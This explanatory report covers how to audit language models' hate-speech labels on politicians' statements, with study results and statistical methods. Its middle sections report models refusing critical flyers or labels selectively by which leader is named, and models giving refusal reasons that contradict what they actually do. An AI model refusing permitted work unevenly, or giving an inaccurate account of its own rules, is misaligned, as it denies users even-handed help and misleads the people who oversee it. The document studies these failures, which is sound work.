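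Mismatch would be a particular problem in a test of hate-speech labels. Suppose a tester attributes "Muslims are rats, and we should drive them out" to a politician known for defending Muslims, and then to one known for attacking them. The model might flag only the second version because it is biased against that politician or party. Or it might do so because it treats the first version as a quotation or irony, and Meta's policy has exceptions for condemnation and satire. The labels alone would not show which reason applied.

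## Refusals, hedged answers and stated reasons when a politician is named

When a tester puts a senator's name above the migrant post and asks whether the post breaks the policy, the model may not return a label. It may decline to judge a politician's statement, or it may explain how supporters and critics would read the post without choosing between the two readings. A program that accepts only two labels will probably discard these answers or count them as "does not violate", and either can distort a comparison between politicians.

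Suppose politicians A and B have each made 100 statements, of which 20 break the policy. The model labels all of A's correctly, so A's flag rate is 20%. It declines to label 15 of B's violating statements and labels B's other 85 statements correctly, flagging 5. B's flag rate is 5.9% if the auditor drops the refusals and 5% if the auditor counts them as permitted, so B looks far less hateful than A. An auditor who records the refusals can report that B's rate is between 5% and 20%, and that the model treated the two names differently.

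Hedged answers need their own category because they can have two causes. Meta's public rule doesn't settle whether the migrant post is a violation, and saying so may be the most accurate answer. If the model hedges regardless of whose name is on the post, the ambiguity is probably in the policy or the post. But when it hedges for only one senator, the name changed the answer, and a flip rate that counts only changes between "violates" and "does not violate" would miss that change.

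Whether a model hedges can also depend on the language of the question. Tang (2026), in *Meta Oversight Board study*, describes research in which ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It replied that China isn't generally considered one when asked in English, but that the answer depends on the definition of democracy when asked in Chinese.

A platform will usually leave up an unlabelled post unless someone sends it to a human reviewer. Politicians can therefore end up with an exemption that isn't in the policy if a model declines to judge their posts.

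### Whether a model should give a verdict

Some people think a general assistant should avoid giving contested verdicts about living politicians. It may talk to millions of people, so even a slight lean towards one party could have a large effect. People who think an assistant is against their side may also stop listening to it on other subjects.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics discuss it with ChatGPT. Without a warning about bias, the conversation lowered agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who first read a strong message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against their party, the drop was 0.86 points, or 28% less. The researchers supplied the message, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's own verdicts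 on politicians would have the same effect. But users seem to notice a slant. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which users overwhelmingly saw some popular models as left-leaning, and more of them trusted answers from models prompted to be neutral.

The opposing position is that declining to answer can be partisan too. If a model labels one party's statements and declines to label the other's, it treats the parties unequally, whatever the reason. Applying a written policy also doesn't require an opinion of the speaker. A model can label "Muslims are rats" a violation of Meta's standard without judging whether the senator who said it is a bigot or deserves to be re-elected.

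These positions mostly concern different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Asking whether a senator is a racist calls for a judgement of character, which an assistant has good reason to leave to the user. Whether a sentence breaks an attached policy is a narrower question, and a model that answers it for private users but not for politicians is failing at the task. The hard case is when a user asks whether a senator's remark is hate speech but supplies no policy. The model then has to rely on its own concept of hate speech or choose a definition. It could reasonably name a published definition, apply it, and mention that other definitions would give a different result.

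### How the companies test even-handedness

According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wants its Claude models to avoid volunteering political opinions and to be able to make the best case for most viewpoints. It rewards this behaviour in training and gives its own chatbot similar instructions. Companies that build products on Claude don't have to follow these standards, so a platform can configure Claude as a moderator that gives verdicts.

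Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same topic from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own, on whether both requests in a pair got equally good help, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. It scored 94% for even-handedness and refused 3% of requests. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 96% and almost never refused. GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66% with 9% refusals. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's even-handedness grades 92% of the time, so favouritism by the grader probably doesn't explain the results. Anthropic later reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

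Scoring refusals separately from caveats is useful because an answer can acknowledge the other side and still do what the user asked. But graders can mistake an evasive answer for a balanced one. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request.

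OpenAI counts both opinions and unjustified refusals as bias. The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A model grades the answers on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
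- covering one side more than the other
- declining a political question without a valid reason

On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), GPT-4o's worst score was 0.107 and o3's was 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones, and refusals were rare. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence of how the model handles political questions.

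xAI puts more weight on the user's choice. The Oversight Board quotes its stated aim to "maximize" user control, and suggests that this may be why Grok 4 Fast almost never declined to give a political opinion. Asked for a yes or no on whether Turkey's president had done a good job, Grok answered "No", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to choose.

The tests by Anthropic and OpenAI measure how models discuss political topics. Neither company's tests have a model apply a hate-speech policy to a politician's statement, so a good score is only weak evidence that the model would label statements consistently when the politician's name changes.

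### US federal purchasing rules

The US government now requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. An executive order of July 2025 set out two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, explains how agencies must apply them. Contracts for language models must now require compliance with the principles, and vendors must supply usage rules, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies may choose to ask for the results of bias tests as well, such as tests with paired political prompts. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

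Vought's memo forbids developers to encode partisan judgements "intentionally", which may not cover a name effect that a model picked up from its training data. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is broader because, by default, it bars a system from systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, whether or not anyone intended it. Contractors must run documented bias tests, including paired prompts where feasible, and the department can withhold payment if they don't correct a failure. A model that declined to label statements by one party's politicians would probably breach this clause.

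A draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, went further on refusals. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies, which would presumably include a rule against judging politicians. The clause also said that vendors wouldn't have to retrain their models, which EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, called contradictory. If a model learned in training to avoid such judgments, retraining might be the only reliable remedy. GSA issued a revised version that incorporated some public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and it took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The quotation above is from the draft, and the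 final clause may differ.

### Ten models and the leaders they would criticise

In July 2026, the Oversight Board published the best evidence that a leader's name affects whether a model answers. Its researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, they asked about a named leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole.

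Two of the seven requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, deserved support, or gave people good reasons to protest. The last two asked the model to justify or satirise violence. The researchers made each request five times, in English and from Australia, and collected 13,524 responses. A 12-billion-parameter version of CoPE, the policy-following model described earlier, classified each response as a refusal or compliance, and matched human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. The Board counted a two-sided answer to a yes-or-no question as a refusal, so its refusal figures include hedged answers.

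On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for permissive ones. The confidence interval is wide (2.75 to 27.1), probably because the comparison covered only ten places.

The averages hide large differences between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write critical material. GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests about permissive places and 24% about restrictive ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 16% and 59%, and for Llama 4 Maverick they were 0% and 30%. This table gives the number of flyers that three of the models wrote about named leaders, out of five requests for each:

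| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (US) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Charles III (UK) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

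A difference of one or two flyers means little with so few attempts. But if a model refused five of ten requests at random, all five refusals would concern the same leader only about once in 126 times.

Some refusals cited a general rule that the model didn't apply to other leaders. Claude declined to write a flyer about Erdogan, citing a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but wrote every flyer requested about Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise Xi, citing a rule against producing content that attacks world leaders, but wrote every flyer requested about six of the other leaders.

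The Board couldn't determine the cause. Gemini's refusals to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia often referred to laws against insulting the monarch. But Claude refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Local law can't explain the results for Taiwan, which doesn't punish such criticism. Claude may have learned that Taiwan is a sensitive subject.

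The average refusal rate for opinion questions was 41% for both permissive and restrictive places. When models did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to say there weren't good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of 145 for permissive places. So models often seem to have advised against protesting in restrictive places out of concern for safety rather than approval of the government. Models that rarely refused also have more weight in these results. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, answered all 60 opinion questions about China, and every answer favoured the authorities.

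Models refused over 90% of the requests involving violence, for both permissive and restrictive places. Only Grok 4 Fast had a clear gap, refusing 61% for permissive places and 89% for restrictive ones.

### From writing flyers to labelling statements

The 14% and 34% refusal rates in the Board's study can't serve as estimates of how often models would decline to label politicians' statements, because the study tested writing rather than labelling. Writing a protest flyer creates new political material that could get someone arrested, while labelling a post only involves judging existing words. The leader is also the target of the flyer, but would be the speaker in an audit of politicians' statements. The opinion questions are closer to labelling, and models' average refusal rate on them did not depend on the kind of government.

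A model's willingness to answer can depend on which politician is named, and an average score can hide this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which focused on American politics, but in another test it refused every request for a flyer about three foreign leaders. The two tests used different instructions as well as different topics. Even so, a vendor's score for fairness between American parties can't replace a test on the politicians whose statements someone plans to label.

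### A model's account of its own rules

Asking the model why it declined doesn't settle the matter, because its stated rule may not describe what it does. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, measured the gap for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini. For each of 45 categories of harmful request, Mittal asked the model when it refuses, when it complies, and whether the framing of a request matters. Another request to a model then classified the stated rule, for example as an absolute refusal or as a refusal with exceptions. In fresh conversations, Mittal sent the models test prompts and compared their behaviour with what their rules predicted:

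consistency = responses that match the stated rule / responses for which the rule makes a prediction

If a model's stated policy is to refuse every request of a certain kind, and it refuses 3 of 10, its consistency in that category is 0.3. Across 47,496 observations, average consistency was 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek and 0.25 for Llama. The most common failure was complying with a request despite a stated policy of always refusing it. DeepSeek's stated policy was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it complied with all ten in the test, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism.

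o4-mini's high score excludes 13 categories in which it gave no usable rule. For one of these, hate speech, its whole answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." The four models gave the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories.

These scores probably overstate how often models break their own rules in ordinary use. About three-quarters of the prompts were reworded versions of others, some in dialect or another language, and a model may fail to recognise a request in that form. Asking for a "safety policy" on proselytising also encourages a model to give a stricter rule than it otherwise would. Mittal describes DeepSeek-V3.1, which classified the rules, as external, but it was one of the four models tested. GPT-4o agreed with 87% of its classifications, so this probably had little effect on the ranking.

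Mittal tested general rules that models stated in advance, while the refusals in the Board's study came with reasons for a single decision. In both cases, the explanation often predicted poorly what the model did with the next request. If a model refuses to label a senator's statement because "I don't judge politicians", that reason therefore needs testing, and a tester can send the same statement under other politicians' names. A stated reason can also suggest which test to run, as Hy4's contrasting reasons for identical sentences about women and other groups did. If a model says it allowed a politician's hateful statement because it read the statement as irony, the tester can add a sentence that rules out irony and see whether the label changes.

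## How to design and read an audit of labels on politicians' statements

Audits of politicians' statements usually make the news when a model flags one party more than the other. The Fox News article *Google Gemini declares only GOP senators violate hate speech policy, zero Democrats* (Murray, 2026) reports one such result. Wynton Hall asked Google's Gemini which senators had made statements that violate its hate-speech policies, and Gemini listed several Republicans and no Democrats. Hall, whose book argues that AI systems are biased against conservatives, presents this as an example of that bias.

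Gemini's answer can't show whether the model is biased, because the model selected the statements itself and the speakers' identities weren't hidden from it. It listed one senator for cosponsoring a bill to exclude transgender students from sports, which isn't a statement. Murray contrasts the list with heated remarks by Democrats, including a congressman's comment that Donald Trump needed to be "eliminated", for which the congressman later apologized. That remark might break a rule on threats, but not a hate-speech policy like Meta's.

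### What could produce the gap

Suppose a model flags 18% of party A's statements and 6.5% of party B's. At least five things could contribute to this flag-rate gap:

- Party A's politicians attack protected groups more often.
- The auditor collected party A's worst remarks and party B's ordinary ones.
- The policy covers the people party A tends to attack but not the people party B does. Meta's standard protects Muslims as a group, for example, but not billionaires.
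- The model is stricter about attacks on some groups than about the same attacks on others, and the two parties attack different groups.
- The model reacts to the politicians' names.

The model is faulty if it applies the policy more strictly to some politicians than to others, or if its labels change with the speaker's name. A lopsided sample is the auditor's mistake, and whoever wrote the policy chose what it covers.

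Researchers who study misinformation have faced the same problem. The Oxford Internet Institute's *social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences* describes a study suggesting that platforms may suspend more conservative users because those users share more misinformation. Unequal suspensions alone are therefore not evidence of a biased policy.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tested whether the gap arose because Democrats flag their opponents or because Republicans post more. They used Community Notes, where users of X propose corrections to posts and a note succeeds only if users who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Posts by Republicans received 60% of the proposed notes and 70% of the successful ones. If the gap came from Democrats flagging their opponents, requiring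 agreement across political lines should have narrowed it, but it widened. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample from X, so the gap didn't arise because Republicans post more. An audit of hate-speech labels can rule out explanations one at a time in the same way, although these figures don't carry over to hate speech.

### Fixing the policy and choosing the statements

The auditor first saves the full policy text and its date, then gives the same text to every model and human labeller. The prompt should ask whether the statement breaks the policy, not whether a platform should remove it.

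The auditor also needs to choose a sampling rule before reading any statements. For example, the auditor could collect every original post by every senator over six months and draw 200 at random for each party. News reports are a poor source because journalists tend to quote the remarks that caused controversy.

A random sample may contain too few violations to be useful. If 1% of posts break the policy, a sample of 200 will include about two that do. The auditor can draw more posts on subjects where violations are more likely, such as immigration or religion, but the choice of subjects can favour one party. Yeste and colleagues based their selection rule on surveys of what Spaniards considered the country's main problems, and fixed it before downloading any posts. An audit based on selected subjects measures how often a party's statements on those subjects break the policy, which may differ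 from the rate across all the party's statements.

Politicians repeat themselves, so the auditor should remove near-copies and limit the number of statements per person. Otherwise one slogan could account for much of a party's total.

### Human labels without names

People then label the same statements against the same policy without seeing who made them. Because labellers' politics can affect their judgements, the auditor should train people from both sides and calculate the gap separately for left-leaning and right-leaning labellers. If both groups find a similar gap, the labellers' politics probably don't explain it. If only one group finds a gap, the auditor should report both figures.

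The panel should label all the statements or a random sample of them. Checking only the statements the model flagged would save time, but the panel would find none of the model's false negatives.

Using language models as judges is cheaper than using a human panel. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated the partisan slant of ChatGPT's answers without being told which answers were personalised. Hiding that information is good practice with any judge. But in a hate-speech audit, model judges can't replace people, because they might apply the same notion of hate speech as the model being tested.

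### The versions of each statement

The model labels every statement in at least four versions, which differ only in the line that gives the author:

| Author line | Why the audit needs it |
|---|---|
| "Not given" | A baseline for the other versions |
| The true author | Shows what happens when a platform includes the name |
| A politician from the other party with a similar office and following | Tests a change of politician on identical words |
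| An invented name | Shows the effect of naming anybody at all |

Suppose a model flags 30 statements when they have no named author, 34 when they carry an invented name and 36 when they carry the true author's name. Four of the six extra flags then seem to come from naming any author at all, and two from who the author is. The Spanish experiment used a crossed design, in which every post appeared under every leader's name, and checked that the model recognised the real leaders but not two invented names.

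A further version could give the party without the name, since a model could react to the party, to the particular politician, or to the combination. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of how five models judged the urgency of emergency patients, shows why this can matter. In the main experiment, changing a patient's gender also changed the first name. When Young and Matthews separated the two for two of the models, changing the stated gender alone was enough to make DeepSeek-V3.1 rate women as less urgent more often than it did men. Gemini 3 Flash showed that bias only when the name and gender changed together.

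The auditor should send each request in a fresh session. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT about the 2026 midterm elections from their own accounts, with its memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The shift is small, but an auditor who used a personal account might partly measure their own politics. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends running reliability tests through a provider's programming interface instead of its website.

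Refusals, hedged answers and answers that a program can't read need their own categories. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 Pro produced no usable results at its highest temperature setting. Such failures were largely due to invalid formatting.

### Repeated runs and the noise floor

Even at temperature zero, a model may change some labels between identical requests, so the auditor sends the version without a name several times. The share of labels that differ between two of these identical runs is the noise floor. The share of labels that change when a name is added is informative only if it is clearly higher than the noise floor.

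In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three models sorted Germans' survey answers twice at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Only Mistral NeMo gave identical labels, although GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 came close. Newer models can vary more on harder tasks. On a linguistic labelling task, agreement between DeepSeek-V4 Pro's runs was only about 0.77 to 0.80 (kappa).

Repeated runs can also agree because the provider returned a stored answer instead of generating a new one. Providers sometimes update a model without telling users, so if the auditor runs all the unnamed versions one week and all the named ones the next, an update could look like an effect of the name. Running the named and unnamed versions together in random order prevents this.

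Young and Matthews decided in advance that a flip rate above 5% would count as sensitivity to gender. Their noise floor was 0.4%. When they changed the patient's gender, the five models changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of their ratings. These ratings had five levels, so they could change more easily than a yes-or-no label. An auditor of hate-speech labels might therefore choose a lower threshold.

### An invented audit of 400 statements

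In this example, a model has labelled 200 statements from each party:

| | Party A | Party B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged without names | 30 (15%) | 12 (6%) | 9 points |
| Flagged with true names | 36 (18%) | 13 (6.5%) | 11.5 points |
| Increase with names | 3 points | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |

So the gap between the parties is 9 points without names, and including the names adds 2.5 points. When the true name appeared, eight labels for party A changed to "violates" and two changed from "violates", a net increase of six. For party B, one label changed to "violates" and none changed from it.

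The McNemar test is a standard way to check whether changes like party A's could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 190 labels that stayed the same. If the name had no effect, each of the ten changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. Ten tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, of which 1 has no tails, 10 have one and 45 have two. The chance of two tails or fewer is therefore 56 in 1,024, or about 5.5%. A split of eight to two in the opposite direction would be just as surprising, so the test doubles this figure:

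p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 ≈ 0.11

If the name had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time (a p-value of about 0.11). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. The audit therefore doesn't show whether names increase the flags on party A's statements.

With four times the data and the same proportions, 32 labels would change to "violates" and 8 would change back. The name effect would still be 3 points, but p would fall to about 0.0002, so chance would be a very poor explanation. The extra data have to come from new statements. An auditor who ran the same 200 statements four times and counted every change separately would get the same p-value without learning much about other statements. It's better to take the majority label from several runs and count each statement once.

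This version of the McNemar test, called the exact test, is very cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed (45/1,024 here) from the two-sided p-value. This lowers p from 0.11 to about 0.07. Across 9,595 scenarios with no true effect and a 5% threshold, the mid-p test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5%, while the exact test's was often below 3%. Either test is defensible, but the auditor has to choose before seeing the results.

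Random variation between runs should change about as many labels in one direction as in the other, so it shouldn't produce a lopsided split, but it can hide a real effect. The test also misses name effects that cancel out. If a name changed 15 labels to "violates" and 15 others from "violates", p would be 1, even though 15% of the 200 labels had changed. Among the models that Young and Matthews tested, Nemotron 3 Super had the highest flip rate, 43.8%, but its changes were nearly balanced between men and women. An audit should therefore report the flip rate as well as the net change.

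A significant result for party A wouldn't show that names widen the gap between the parties, because names might raise party B's flags just as much. The estimate is that names widen the gap by 2.5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.2 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to 5.7 points. With four times the data and the same estimate, the range would be roughly 0.9 to 4.1.

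### What the other nine points could mean

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 9-point difference, which has a margin of error of about 6 points. But the difference doesn't yet show whether the model is biased. Party A's statements may really break the policy more often. Or the model may be stricter about attacks on the groups that party A targets, or may recognise the speakers from their words even though it wasn't given their names.

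The human labels can help to separate these explanations. Let h be the share of a party's statements that the panel labels as violations, m the share the model flags without names, and n the share it flags with them. The gap then splits into three parts:

n_A − n_B = (h_A − h_B) + [(m_A − h_A) − (m_B − h_B)] + [(n_A − m_A) − (n_B − m_B)]

Suppose the panel finds 20 violations among party A's statements and 12 among party B's, or 10% and 6%. In percentage points, the calculation is:

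11.5 = (10 − 6) + [(15 − 10) − (6 − 6)] + [(18 − 15) − (6.5 − 6)] = 4 + 5 + 2.5

The panel finds a gap of 4 points. The model adds 5 points by being stricter than the panel about party A, and the names add another 2.5.

If the panel had found 30 and 12 violations, the model's gap without names would match the panel's. If it had found 36 and 12, the panel's gap would be 12 points, and the model's smaller gap of 9 would suggest it was too lenient towards party A. A 9-point gap can therefore be consistent with bias against party A, bias in its favour, or neither. Matching totals also need checking, because the model might have missed ten of party A's violations and wrongly flagged ten of its other statements.

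To find out why the model is stricter than the panel, the auditor can group the model's errors by target and then change only the target in the disputed statements, as Wang and Song did with HateCheck. The original and new targets should be groups that the policy protects equally.

The panel's own gap needs checking too. Labelling the same statements under a different policy, such as one that protects migrants from all insults, shows how much of the gap depends on the policy. Labelling a fresh sample, drawn by another reasonable sampling rule, shows how much depends on the choice of statements. The result will still depend on the policies and samples used, so the report should always name them.

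### Text that reveals its author

Removing the name from a statement doesn't always make it anonymous. "My government has cut taxes" can only come from someone in government, and a slogan or a mention of a home state can reveal more. If the model infers who the author is, the 9 points include part of the effect of the author's identity, and the measured name effect is too small. Yeste and colleagues acknowledge that their unnamed posts were not fully anonymous.

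Young and Matthews found that apparently minor details can affect a model's ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated women as less urgent more often than it did men. This imbalance disappeared when the researchers removed the patient's name, gender and age, but some of it returned when they kept the age.

An auditor can test whether the model recognizes a politician's party by asking it, in a separate session, which party each statement comes from. If the two parties have equal numbers of statements, guessing would be right half the time. A model that is right 80% of the time can often work out the party, and the auditor should report results separately for the statements the model can't place. Paraphrasing can remove a politician's style, but it may also soften or sharpen an insult, so people would have to label the new wording.

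Famous quotations pose a related problem, because a model may have seen a notorious remark in training alongside articles calling it racist, and may repeat that judgement without applying the policy. Putting another politician's name on the remark won't help, because the model may still associate the words with the original speaker. To test for memorisation, the auditor can give the model the first half of the statement and ask for the rest. A word-for-word completion is strong evidence of memorisation, but a failure doesn't rule it out. It is safer to use statements made after the model's training data end, with web search turned off.

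### Implausible swaps and missing context

People should rate how plausible each attribution is before anyone sees the labels, because implausibility alone can change a label. The auditor can then check whether the politician's name also affects the labels when the attribution is plausible.

An auditor can also write statements that any politician could have made. Elbouanani and colleagues compared the model-written sentences in their larger audit with real text. For Llama 3 70B, bias scores from the two sets correlated at 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the dataset and language. The comparison covered tasks such as classifying sentiment and detecting fake news, but not hate speech. An auditor could use real statements to measure the flag-rate gap and invented ones as an additional test of whether the politician's name affects the label.

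Cutting a statement out of its context can also change the correct label. "They are animals, and we will deport them" attacks migrants if the previous sentence is about migrants in general. If that sentence is about four men convicted of murder, Meta's exemption for groups described as having carried out violent crimes may apply. Missing context skews the comparison between parties if party A's statements come from short clips and party B's from full speeches. The auditor should include each post in full, include the same amount of surrounding text for every speech, and leave out replies that make no sense without the post they answer.

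### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

An auditor who tries many prompts and reports only the most striking result can find a party gap or a name effect almost at will. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions, intentional or not, that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings.

One study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two sets of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt did show a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this still happened in 69.7% of cases. Where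 the human labels did show a difference, some combination showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3% of cases.

Honest researchers can also get wrong results. With the best models, a reasonable choice of prompt still led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. On one task, even labels with an F1 of 96% led to wrong conclusions in 16% of cases. The risk was highest when p was close to 0.05, so results like the invented audit's 0.07 or 0.11 call for caution.

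These rates may be overestimates for an audit with current models. The best models in the experiment included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are now old. The researchers also counted a conclusion as wrong if human labels gave a p-value of 0.04 and the model's gave 0.06, although the two results would be almost the same. However, they report that their estimates remained largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

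The experiment is most relevant to the 9-point gap, because it also compared different sets of texts. Estimates of a name effect are less vulnerable to labelling errors, since the model labels the same statement twice and any error that doesn't depend on the name cancels out. But an auditor can still try many prompts until one shows an effect. If 20 prompts each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The true figure would be lower, because the prompts would all use the same statements and so their results wouldn't be independent.

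Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and tests in advance and report the results of every combination they try. Three models and three prompts, for example, would give nine results to report. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also advises keeping detailed logs of prompts, settings and outputs, which would let critics look for missing runs.

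Human labels also help guard against false positives. In the same experiment, 100 randomly chosen human labels, used alone, produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% for human and model labels combined without any correction. The comparison favours human labels, because the researchers drew them from the same set that defined the right answers. Small human samples also miss many real differences. Researchers can use a human-labelled sample to correct the model's totals statistically, but this too reduces false positives while missing more real differences.

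### Reading the results

An audit will often produce more than one of these patterns:

| Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The model and labellers from both sides find a similar gap without names, and names add little, with a narrow margin of error | Party A's sampled statements break this policy more often, and there is little sign that the model adds to the gap |
| The model finds a gap without names, but the human labellers don't | The model is stricter than people about party A's statements, perhaps because of their targets or because it recognises the speakers |
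| Left-leaning and right-leaning labellers find different gaps | The size of the gap depends on who interprets the policy |
| The gap shrinks or grows under another policy | Part of the gap comes from what the policy covers |
| True and invented names raise flags equally | Naming a speaker affects labels, but there is no sign that the politician's identity does |
| Party A's names raise flags more than party B's on the same plausible statements, beyond the noise | The politician's identity affects the label, though the reason may still be unclear |
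| The flip rate is well above the noise floor, but changes in both directions balance | Names make labels less consistent without favouring either party overall |
| Few labels change, and the margin of error is wide | The audit is too small to detect or rule out a name effect |
| The model declines to label one party's statements more often | The flag rates aren't comparable unless the auditor reports a range that allows for refusals |
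| The effect appears with only one model or prompt | The finding applies at most to that combination and needs a new sample to confirm it |
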